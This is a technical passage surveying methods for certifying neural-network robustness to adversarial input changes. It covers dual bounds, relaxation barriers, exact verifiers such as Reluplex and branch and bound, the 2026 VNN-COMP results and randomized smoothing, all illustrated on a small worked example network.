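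For the small network at the origin, the constant in class A's score contributes 1, and x contributes nothing. Each ReLU output has weight q = -1 in the margin, and u / (u - l) is 1/2, so p = -1/2 for both. Passing these numbers back through the first layer gives q_0 = (-1, 0), which costs epsilon. The two uncertain ReLUs cost 2 epsilon · 1/2 each. The total is

J = 1 - epsilon - 2 epsilon = 1 - 3 epsilon,

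the same as the minimum of the linear program. On larger networks J usually falls below that minimum, since Wong and Kolter fix the free numbers by formula instead of searching for the best ones.

The calculation resembles backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in training. A program finds the bounds l and u by applying the same formula to each neuron in turn, as if that neuron were the network's output. This step takes the most computation because it needs one pass for every input coordinate and another for every uncertain ReLU. Wong and Kolter considered this infeasible for ImageNet.

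For l2 changes, the formula differs only in that |q_0| becomes a Euclidean length, while the neurons' ranges shrink. At the origin, J is then 1 - 2.41 epsilon, which certifies changes up to 0.41. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants certified the full 0.5 in that norm, so neither method is always better.

### Why only a positive J decides anything

J is a lower bound on the margin over one rival class, so if J is positive for every rival, the decision cannot change within the ball. Wong and Kolter also accept J = 0, which allows a rival to tie with the predicted class at the edge of the ball.

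A negative J shows that the relaxed network could change its decision, but the original network might not. In the small network at epsilon = 0.4, J is -0.2 but the true worst-case margin is 0.2, so the decision is safe. At epsilon = 0.6, J is -0.8 and the true margin is -0.2, so an adversarial example exists.

Wong and Kolter's digit classifier shows how often this happens with ordinary training. At epsilon = 0.1, projected gradient descent caused errors on 82 percent of test images. For the other 18 percent, it found no adversarial example and J gave no proof. The correctly classified images typically had certified radii of about 0.007. After training the same design to make J large, Wong and Kolter could certify 94 percent of test images at epsilon = 0.1.

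J also gets looser as epsilon grows, because more ReLUs become uncertain. When Wong and Kolter plotted the possible outputs of small random networks, the convex region fitted the true one closely at epsilon = 0.05 but was far larger at 0.25.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that choosing better lines, or solving the linear program exactly, can tighten the bounds only up to a limit. Any method that encloses each ReLU separately, given the range of its input, can do no better than the linear program with triangles, and neither can the corresponding dual methods. This limit, which they call a "convex relaxation barrier", applies to Fast-Lin, CROWN and J.

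To find out how much the barrier matters, they solved the linear programs exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. Even these exact solutions left certificates and attacks 1.5 to 5 times apart on MNIST, as the first section described, and 1.5 to 2 times apart on ten CIFAR-10 images. A second experiment used an exact verifier, which helps show whether such a gap comes from loose certificates or weak attacks. The table gives percentages of MNIST test images for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first column of results shows the percentage that the network misclassifies or that have a known adversarial example. The other three show the percentage that each method failed to certify.

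| Training | Epsilon | Known failures | Exact verifier, one-hour limit | Triangles, solved exactly | Fast dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

Solving the programs exactly certified about 10 percent more of the images in the first two rows. However, at least 17 percent of the images in the first row and 27 percent in the second remained uncertified even though the exact verifier had proved them robust. The triangles themselves cause this gap. In the last row the gap is under 3 percent, so the barrier matters much less for a network trained with such bounds.

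Salman and colleagues give several causes for the loose bounds. The method gives each neuron in a layer its own range without accounting for which values can occur together. Loose ranges in early layers make later ranges looser, and each uncertain ReLU adds more error. Exact search addresses this last cause by splitting an uncertain ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case.

### Relaxations outside the barrier

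*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) used a different kind of convex problem, a semidefinite program, whose unknown is a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. Its certificate covered only fully connected networks with two layers of weights. On MNIST at epsilon = 0.1, it guaranteed an error of at most 35 percent, against 5.8 percent for Wong and Kolter's deeper convolutional network. These results differ in both the bound and the network, so they don't compare the bounds alone. On the smaller networks that Raghunathan and colleagues had used, Wong and Kolter reached a lower guaranteed error but a higher ordinary error.

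Raghunathan and colleagues extended the idea to deeper networks later that year. The constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a·(a - z) = 0 exactly define a ReLU's output a for an input z. The semidefinite program treats products such as a·z as entries of its matrix, and is a relaxation only because it does not require these entries to be actual products of the same numbers. Since the matrix also contains products of different neurons' values, the program can use relationships between neurons that the triangles leave out.

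For the small network, a·(a - z) = 0 can be rewritten as (a - z/2)² = z²/4. Adding this over both ReLUs limits the sum of the two squares (a - z/2)² to (x1² + x2²)/2, which is at most epsilon². The two differences a - z/2 can then add up to at most √2 epsilon. B's score is x1 plus these differences, so it is at most 2.41 epsilon. This certifies the origin up to 0.41 in l-infinity, an improvement on the 1/3 obtained with the triangles. However, the method is slow. Li and colleagues report that a network with about a thousand neurons takes several hours to a day, even with a specialised solver, and recommend other methods.

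*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. Its method encloses the ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. In the small network, ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most epsilon + x2 everywhere in the ball, and ReLU(x1 - x2) is at most epsilon - x2. Their sum is therefore at most 2 epsilon, and this bound is exact and certifies the full 0.5. In general, enclosing a neuron this way can require exponentially many inequalities, so practical methods search for the useful ones. The fast version of the 2020 method outperformed the best possible method within the barrier on a standard set of test networks.

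Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius within a constant factor of the true one for every ReLU network.

### A procedure for issuing certificates

A computed J becomes useful in a machine only when something acts on it. *Method, Apparatus and Computer Program for generating robust automated learning systems*, which the German engineering company Bosch filed in Canada in October 2018 as patent application CA 3022728, describes the whole sequence. Its J has the same form as Wong and Kolter's, with additions for networks in which some connections skip layers. For an input that arrives from a camera or another sensor, the procedure runs as follows:

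1. The network classifies the input.
2. For every other class, a program computes J for the margin between the predicted class and that class.
3. The program compares the results with a threshold, which is zero or a small positive number that serves as a safety margin.
4. If every J passes, the program issues a robustness certificate or an authorisation signal, preferably encrypted to prevent tampering.
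5. A control unit checks for the certificate before it uses the classification. If the certificate is present, the unit releases the command to an actuator, such as a brake, an engine or a door lock. Otherwise it can discard the command.

At the origin of the small network with epsilon = 0.3, the prediction is A, the only rival is B, and J is 0.1. The program issues a certificate with a threshold of zero or 0.05, but does not with a threshold of 0.15. A threshold t reduces the certified radius here from 1/3 to (1 - t)/3, but protects against errors smaller than t in the computed J, for instance from rounding.

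Like any certified classification, one that the procedure releases may be stable but wrong. The procedure will also reject many harmless inputs if the network is hard to certify. At epsilon = 0.1, it would have rejected every correct answer from Wong and Kolter's ordinary digit classifier. A vehicle that discards a command also needs a safe alternative.

Encryption hides the content of a message, but on its own it does not prove who wrote the message or that nobody altered it. Proving that requires a digital signature or an authentication code. Neither would help if an attacker could change the program that computes J.

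The application also includes a shortcut that would undermine the guarantee. To save time, the shortcut estimates |q_0| by multiplying q_0 by lists of random numbers from a Cauchy distribution and taking the median absolute value of the results. The application proposes this mainly for training but also allows it for testing an input. The median is below the true value about half the time, and a value that is too low makes J too high. A certificate from the shortcut is therefore only an estimate, like a CLEVER score, unless the safety margin provably covers the error.

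Another proposal aims to tighten the bounds by adding linear inequalities that jointly restrict several neurons in a layer. This addresses one of the causes of looseness that Salman and colleagues later listed. A patent application describes what its applicant wants to protect, but it is not evidence that anyone has built the system or measured how often it would issue a certificate.

### Searching for the largest epsilon

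The same J can be used to find a safe radius, by searching for the largest epsilon at which J is non-negative for every rival class. No simple formula gives this epsilon, because J depends on it both directly and through the ranges l and u of every neuron. Each trial value therefore requires recalculating those ranges.

The Bosch application lists three ways to search: binary search, raising epsilon in small steps while J stays positive, and Newton's method. Newton's method uses the current slope of J to predict where J will reach zero. At the origin of the small network, J falls by 3 for each unit of epsilon. Starting from epsilon = 0.1, where J is 0.7, one step gives 0.1 + 0.7/3 = 1/3, where J is zero. Wong and Kolter needed five or six steps per image on their digit classifiers.

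At the input (-1, 0), both hidden sums equal -1, so both ReLUs are certainly off up to epsilon = 0.5 and J stays at 1. J has zero slope in this range, so Newton's method can't compute a step and the search has to use another rule. Beyond 0.5 the ReLUs become uncertain and J is 2.5 - 3 epsilon, which reaches zero at 0.83. Interval bounds would give 0.75, and the true l-infinity distance is 1.

The guarantee holds even if the search is imperfect. Any epsilon at which the program has found J to be positive is safe, and so is every smaller one, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger. If the search stops early, the certified radius is just smaller than it could have been. The application also describes repeating the search for several inputs and keeping the smallest radius, which is a step towards scoring a whole classifier.

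## Exact verification, from 2017

When a lower bound on the margin is negative, a complete verifier continues until it either proves that the decision is constant or finds an adversarial example. Most complete verifiers split the problem, treating the inputs that turn an uncertain ReLU on separately from those that turn it off. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program gives its exact smallest margin. The obstacle is the number of cases, since n uncertain ReLUs can have up to 2^n on-off patterns.

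At the origin of the small network, the triangles gave a margin of at least 1 - 3 epsilon. At epsilon = 0.4 this is -0.2, which decides nothing. Suppose a verifier now splits on the sign of x1 + x2. If the sum is negative, the margin is at least 0.2 and that case is closed. If it is not, the bound is still -0.2, so the verifier also splits on the sign of x1 - x2. This leaves three cases:

- x1 + x2 is negative, and B scores ReLU(x1 - x2);
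- x1 + x2 is at least zero and x1 - x2 is negative, and B scores x1 + x2;
- both are at least zero, and B scores 2·x1.

B's highest score is 2 epsilon in each case, so the worst-case margin is exactly 1 - 2 epsilon. The verifier can therefore certify every epsilon below the critical value of 0.5. At epsilon = 0.6, the last case contains the adversarial example (0.6, 0), where B scores 1.2.

### Reluplex

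Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. Their program searches for a counterexample, such as an input in the ball at which a rival class wins. It uses two variables for each ReLU, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and lets them disagree for a while. The search works as follows:

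1. Give every variable a trial value.
2. If a variable is outside its permitted range, move it back and adjust others so that the network's linear equations still hold.
3. If a ReLU's output doesn't match its input, change one of the two.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five corrections, split it into an "on" case and an "off" case.
5. Stop with a counterexample when all the values agree, or with a proof when every case has led to a contradiction.

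Postponing the splits saves a lot of work. The program also keeps narrowing the variables' ranges, and Katz and colleagues found that after it had split about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

Katz et al. tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres. In the longest test, Reluplex checked whether the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total, using 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. That is far fewer splits than the 2 to the power 300 possible patterns of active and inactive ReLUs in a single network.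 In another test, Reluplex found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

Robustness checks became much slower as epsilon grew. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to certify robustness at epsilon = 0.01 and 4 hours at epsilon = 0.1.

### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. But a method that always decided quickly whether one exists could be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them.

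The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes all of them true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not r" becomes 1 - r. For a clause with terms t1, t2 and t3, the expression

1 - ReLU(1 - (t1 + t2 + t3))

is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all are false. With n clauses, the sum of these expressions is n exactly when every clause is true.

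Inputs to a network can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude those values. The expression Katz and colleagues use for this step fails because it accepts an input of 0.5. The theorem still holds because other expressions work, such as x - ReLU(2x - 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If this expression is subtracted from the sum once for each input, the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. The inputs range over a box from 0 to 1, which is an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5. Deciding whether a rival class can reach a score of n in that ball is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT.

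This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks can be much easier.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, improved on earlier verifiers that used such programs. For an uncertain ReLU with input z between l and u and output a, they add a switch d, which must be 0 or 1, and require that

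- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z;
- a ≤ u · d;
- a ≤ z - l · (1 - d).

These conditions force a to be zero when d = 0 and to equal z when d = 1. If d could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle from the previous section, so the software can start from the triangle bound and tighten it by fixing switches at 0 or 1.

Tjeng and colleagues worked to reduce the number of uncertain ReLUs, because only those need a switch. Their program computes each ReLU's range over the inputs in the ball, first with fast interval arithmetic and then with linear programs only where the sign is still in doubt. When they instead computed the ranges over all possible images, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. The program also drops any rival class that it can prove the network will not choose for any input in the ball.

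On small digit classifiers, it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. It was also the first to determine the robustness of all 10,000 MNIST test images for several networks. The table shows the results for a small convolutional design trained on Wong and Kolter's dual bound, with a separate network for each epsilon. All figures are percentages of test images. The last three columns include images that the network misclassifies even when they are unchanged.

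| Epsilon | Ordinary error | Errors found by projected gradient descent | Exact worst-case error | Earlier guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 62.49 |

At epsilon = 0.1, the attack missed 27 vulnerable images and the dual bound failed to certify 144 robust ones, so most of the gap between attack and certificate came from the loose bound. At epsilon = 0.4, the attack missed 976 images, so its misses also accounted for a large part of the gap. Tjeng and colleagues found that the attack was most likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball.

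The running time depended more on the number of uncertain ReLUs than on the size of the network. Two networks each had 4,804 ReLUs. In the one trained on the dual bound, an average of 121 were uncertain at epsilon = 0.1, and each image took 3.5 seconds. In the other, trained on adversarial examples, 546 were uncertain. Each image took 136 seconds, and about 3 percent of images were still undecided at the 20-minute time limit.

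This also explains how the verifier could handle a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units and run out of time on only 0.31 percent of the images. That network had been trained to be certifiable at epsilon = 8/255, and it misclassified 73 percent of unchanged test images. In 2020, Li and colleagues put the limit for networks without such training at about 10,000 neurons and six layers.

### Branch and bound on a GPU

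Branch and bound combines splitting with the fast bounds of the previous section. A program computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball and, if the bound is not positive, splits one uncertain ReLU to create two subproblems. It bounds each subproblem, discards any with a positive bound and splits the others again. When no subproblems remain, it issues a certificate.

Each bound must be quick to compute, because there can be thousands of subproblems. CROWN, which carries straight lines back to the input, runs efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs), while linear programming software does not. However, CROWN can't use the condition that a split introduces. After a split adds the condition that x1 + x2 is at least zero, CROWN still computes bounds as if the input could be anywhere in the ball. The bounds are looser than necessary, and the program may not detect that a subproblem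 contains no inputs. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this by adding a multiplier, beta, for each split.

The small network shows how a multiplier helps. Take the input (-1, 0) and epsilon = 0.9, where the dual bound J is -0.2, and split on x1 + x2. In the case where this sum is at least zero, x1 - x2 still appears to range from -2.8 to 0.8. The second ReLU is therefore uncertain, and the bound stays at -0.2. But adding a multiple of a non-negative number cannot make x1 - x2 smaller, so for every beta ≥ 0,

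x1 - x2 ≤ (x1 - x2) + beta · (x1 + x2).

With beta = 1, the right-hand side is 2·x1. Every input in this ball has x1 at most -0.1, so x1 - x2 is at most -0.2 and the second ReLU is off. B then scores at most 0.8, and the margin is at least 0.2. In the other case, where x1 + x2 is negative, B also scores at most 0.8. One split is therefore enough to certify the ball.

Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the program can improve the multipliers with a few steps of gradient ascent and stop after any of them. Wang and colleagues report that their verifier was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. If a user stops the search early, the lowest bound among the current subproblems is still a valid lower bound on the margin.

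The number of subproblems ranges from 163 to 2,535 for the five networks, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, listed in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers observed that the bound nearly always rises after a split, so checking it every time is wasteful. Their program splits several ReLUs at once and then searches backwards for the point at which the bound became positive, which cut the average running time by 17 to 30 percent.

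### Finding the critical epsilon

A complete verifier gives a yes-or-no result for one epsilon, but repeated calls can locate the critical epsilon as closely as desired. In *Reluplex*, the results for one aircraft input put the critical epsilon between 0.025 and 0.05, and binary search could have narrowed this range further. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses binary search for transformers, starting with the interval from 0 to 0.01.

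For the small network at the origin, a search with a complete verifier approaches 0.5, while the same search with J stops at 1/3. If the verifier runs out of time at some epsilon, the search must treat that value as uncertified, so the radius may come out too small. Mixed-integer programs can instead minimise the distance to an adversarial example directly, in a single run. Tjeng and colleagues did this for 100 digits and found that the best l-infinity radius from fast bounds was less than half the true distance.

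### Boxes with a different width for each coordinate

An l-infinity ball allows every coordinate to change by up to the same amount, even if the network is far more sensitive to some coordinates than to others. Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal*, instead certify boxes whose sides can have different lengths. Their program repeatedly changes a box and uses a verifier to check whether the decision is still constant inside it. The final box is maximal, meaning it cannot grow in any direction without the decision changing somewhere inside it.

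An input can have many maximal boxes. Suppose both inputs of the small network must lie between -1 and 1. The network predicts A wherever x1 is below 0.5 and x1 plus the absolute value of x2 is below 1. Ignoring ties at the edges, one maximal box has x1 between -1 and 0.5 and x2 between -0.5 and 0.5. Another has x1 between -1 and 0.25 and x2 between -0.75 and 0.75. Their areas are 1.5 and 1.875, compared with 1 for the largest safe ball. Papamichail and colleagues proved that finding the best safe box is intractable in general.

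They also study the opposite kind of box, outside which the decision always changes. In the example, the smallest one lets x1 go up to 0.5 and x2 take any permitted value. Finding the smallest such box is easier, and the number of verifier calls grows only polynomially. One reason is that there is only one smallest box, because if the decision changes everywhere outside each of two boxes, it also changes everywhere outside their overlap. Each call can still be slow. For ordinary l-infinity balls, the number of calls is logarithmic, as in binary search.

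### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. The main part of the 2026 edition had 3,373 instances in 24 groups. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues scaled the scores so that the best verifier in each group received 100 points, for a maximum total of 2,400. The table shows the top five of the 13 entrants, and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

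| Verifier | Score | Instances settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, was developed from Wang and colleagues' method and had also won in 2021. It settled 94 percent of the instances, although the organisers marked one of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes CROWN bounds without splitting. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs, so the extra work in the leading verifiers mainly produces proofs.

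Vibecheck came second, settling 98 percent as many instances as the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck combines several known techniques, including mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

The winner's 94 percent applies to a particular mix of problems. Entrants proposed many of the groups and voted on which ones to include. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Some proposers removed instances that were too easy. Nearly a third of the instances, 1,080, came from a single group about sentence classification. Its networks have about 4,000 weights and classify sentences using 30 numbers that a language model computes from each one. The verifiers checked only these small classifiers, not the language model.

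The other groups covered the ACAS Xu networks, image classifiers, malware detectors, controllers, database indexes and models of power grids. Many of the properties in these groups were not about robustness. One group consisted of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks in the same way as in the proof of NP-completeness, to test whether the verifiers were correct.

The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, in the image classifier VGGNet16. Only 18 instances used VGGNet16, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. An image generator with up to 68 million weights had only five inputs that could vary. The main CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million weights.

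The proposers had to shrink the networks for newer designs. The two vision transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and classified about 60 percent of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifiers had to prove robustness to a change of one brightness step per colour value. An object detector based on YOLOv2 had a much smaller core than the original and took images of 52 by 52 pixels. By comparison, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than two million times as many as the larger transformer.

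## Certificates from random sampling, from 2018

Exact verifiers are limited to fairly small networks because they have to account for every uncertain ReLU. Randomized smoothing only has to run the network, so it also works on larger ones. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, uses the network to classify each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The original network is called the base network, and the new classifier built around it is called the smoothed classifier. If one class wins by enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the winner.

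The standard noise is Gaussian: each coordinate receives its own random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma). If f is the base network, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable.

The theorem makes no assumptions about f, so the base network can have any size or design.

### From privacy to robustness

The first guarantee of this kind came from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing the people in it. Random noise in the computation ensures that changing one record barely affects the probability of any result. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. For two inputs within the allowed distance, the noise ensures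 that the probability of any result at one is at most e^a times its probability at the other, plus b. Average class scores between 0 and 1 obey the same limit. The winning class therefore keeps its lead if

its average score > e^(2a) · (the runner-up's average score) + (1 + e^a) · b.

The exponent is 2a because an attacker can lower the winner's score by a factor of e^a and raise the rival's by the same factor.

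Lecuyer and colleagues called their system PixelDP and used it to issue the first certificates for ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They put the noise into a small, separately trained network in front of Inception-v3, so they did not have to train the large classifier from scratch. Certified accuracy was about 60 percent at an l2 distance of 0.1.

This guarantee was loose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) obtained larger radii by using Rényi divergence, a different measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can support. If σ is 0.5, there are two classes, and the base network returns the winning class on 99 percent of noisy copies,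 the original formula gives a radius of 0.28, the Rényi formula gives 0.95, and the 2019 formula gives 1.16.

### The radius and its proof

Let pA be the probability that the base network returns the winning class, A, on a noisy copy of x, and let pB be the probability for the runner-up, B. The smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within an l2 distance of

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) - Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Half of a standard bell curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 99 percent lies below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With two classes, pB is 1 - pA and the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

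The proof finds the worst base network that has these probabilities:

1. An attacker moves the input by a vector δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it and keeps its shape.
2. The base network returns A in some region of the input space, which holds a share pA of the original cloud. The worst such region holds as little as possible of the shifted cloud.
3. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the worst region consists of the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
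4. To hold a share pA of the original cloud, the region must extend a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) beyond x. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by the length of δ, written |δ|. A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) - |δ|/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability.
5. By the same argument, B's share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + |δ|/σ). The first share exceeds the second exactly when |δ| is less than R.

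In the small network from the first section, 78.8 percent of noisy copies of the origin get class A when σ is 0.5. Since Φ⁻¹(0.788) is 0.80, the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40. The smoothed classifier actually switches to B at about 0.42 when the input moves to the right, so the certified radius is only about 0.02 short of the distance to the switch in that direction. The certified radius is 0.49 for σ = 0.25 but only 0.12 for σ = 1, because the larger noise moves almost half of the copies into B's region.

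Similar theorems exist for other kinds of noise. Li, Wang and colleagues used Laplace noise to certify robustness to changes measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the idea to the labels of training data.

### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from pA and pB alone. For every change longer than R, there is a base network with the same two probabilities whose smoothed classifier changes its decision. If the base network is linear and has two classes, smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and R equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

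For other networks the true distance can be larger than R, and further measurements can justify a larger radius. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses the slope of pA, which is how quickly pA changes as the input moves. If pA is 0.6 and its slope at x is zero, the boundary cannot be the single flat one of the worst case, and the radius rises from 0.25σ to about 0.68σ. If the slope is as steep as it can be for that value of pA, the radius stays the same.

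### Issuing a certificate from samples

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so a program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used the following procedure and settings in most of their experiments:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input, and take the most frequent class as the guess.
2. Classify n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count how many get the guessed class.
3. Compute a one-sided lower confidence bound on pA from this count. The bound exceeds the true pA with a probability of at most alpha = 0.001.
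4. If the bound is above 1/2, issue a certificate with radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the guessed class may have won the first vote partly by luck, and its share of that vote would then overstate its probability. If the guess is wrong, the program will almost always abstain, because only the true winner can have a probability above 1/2. The program also assumes the worst case for the runner-up, which is that a single rival class has all the remaining probability.

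Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree. The lower bound on pA is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹ of this is 2.29, and the certified radius is 1.15. The allowance for sampling error reduces the radius by only about 0.02.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the true pA could be 1 and the true radius infinite. But a network with pA slightly below 1 could have produced the same count. The lower bound is alpha^(1/n), here 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.91. No result from 100,000 samples can certify more than this at σ = 0.5. The cap rises slowly with the number of samples:

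| Samples, all in agreement | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

The cap is proportional to σ, so small amounts of noise can't certify large distances. At σ = 0.05, the small network assigns class A to practically every noisy copy of the origin. The exact formula gives a distance of 0.5, but 100,000 samples certify only 0.19.

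### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of the base network. The two classifiers can disagree even on an unchanged input. At (0.45, 0), the small network predicts A, but its smoothed version with σ = 0.5 predicts B.

Each run of the procedure also has a probability of at most alpha of issuing a false certificate. With alpha = 0.001, that allows an average of up to ten false certificates on 10,000 test images. Rerunning the procedure on a rejected input until it passes invalidates this limit, because 1,000 attempts with a 0.1 percent chance of error each would produce at least one false certificate 63 percent of the time. The actual error rate is usually lower than alpha, since an overestimate of pA leads to a false certificate only if the smoothed classifier changes its decision within the reported radius.

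Hu and colleagues, who built the Lipschitz network LipNeXt, consider even a 0.1 percent error rate unacceptable in security-critical uses, and argue that reducing it takes many more samples. But if all 100,000 copies agree, lowering alpha from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, and doubling the number of samples restores the original radius. The risk of error still never reaches zero, and the theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide.

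A deployed program also has to estimate the winner of the vote. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains if the two leading classes are too close to separate statistically. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12 percent of images when it drew 100 samples per image and on 1 percent when it drew 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote may be nearly tied. The certificate still holds because the true winner hasn't changed, but the program may give no answer.

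### A threshold on the radius

Cohen and Kolter also applied for a patent on the method with Frank Schmidt. The applicants were Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch, the company behind the procedure based on the dual bound J. Cohen, Kolter and Schmidt (2021), in *Device And Method To Improve The Robustness Against 'adversarial Examples'*, use the radius R as the robustness indicator:

1. A sensor supplies an input, such as a camera image.
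2. The program estimates pA and pB from noisy copies and computes R.
3. It compares R with a preset threshold, and treats the classifier as robust at this input only if R is larger.
4. If R is too small, the control unit switches the actuator to a safe mode.

With a threshold of 1.0, the input with 99 percent agreement passes because its radius is 1.15. This threshold is the size of change that the certificate has to cover, whereas J's threshold is near zero and the size of the attack enters the calculation as epsilon. The application suggests basing the radius threshold on the noise in the sensor's signals. That would be too low for security if an attacker can make changes larger than the noise.

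The application lists other responses to a low radius. The camera can zoom in on the doubtful region, or the machine can send the input to a remote server, where a human expert may label it for further training.

Certification by sampling can be too slow for a moving vehicle. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples. Classifying 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and if all 100 receive the same label, that is enough to certify a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. The check is therefore much faster when only a small radius is required, but only for inputs on which the vote is almost unanimous.

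### Why the base network needs help with noise

The noise is far larger than the changes the certificate covers. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of about 194, which is 100 times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. An ordinary classifier has not been trained on such images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that smoothing one usually gives poor results because the base network doesn't classify noisy images reliably.

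Lecuyer et al. and Cohen et al. dealt with this by training on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base network.

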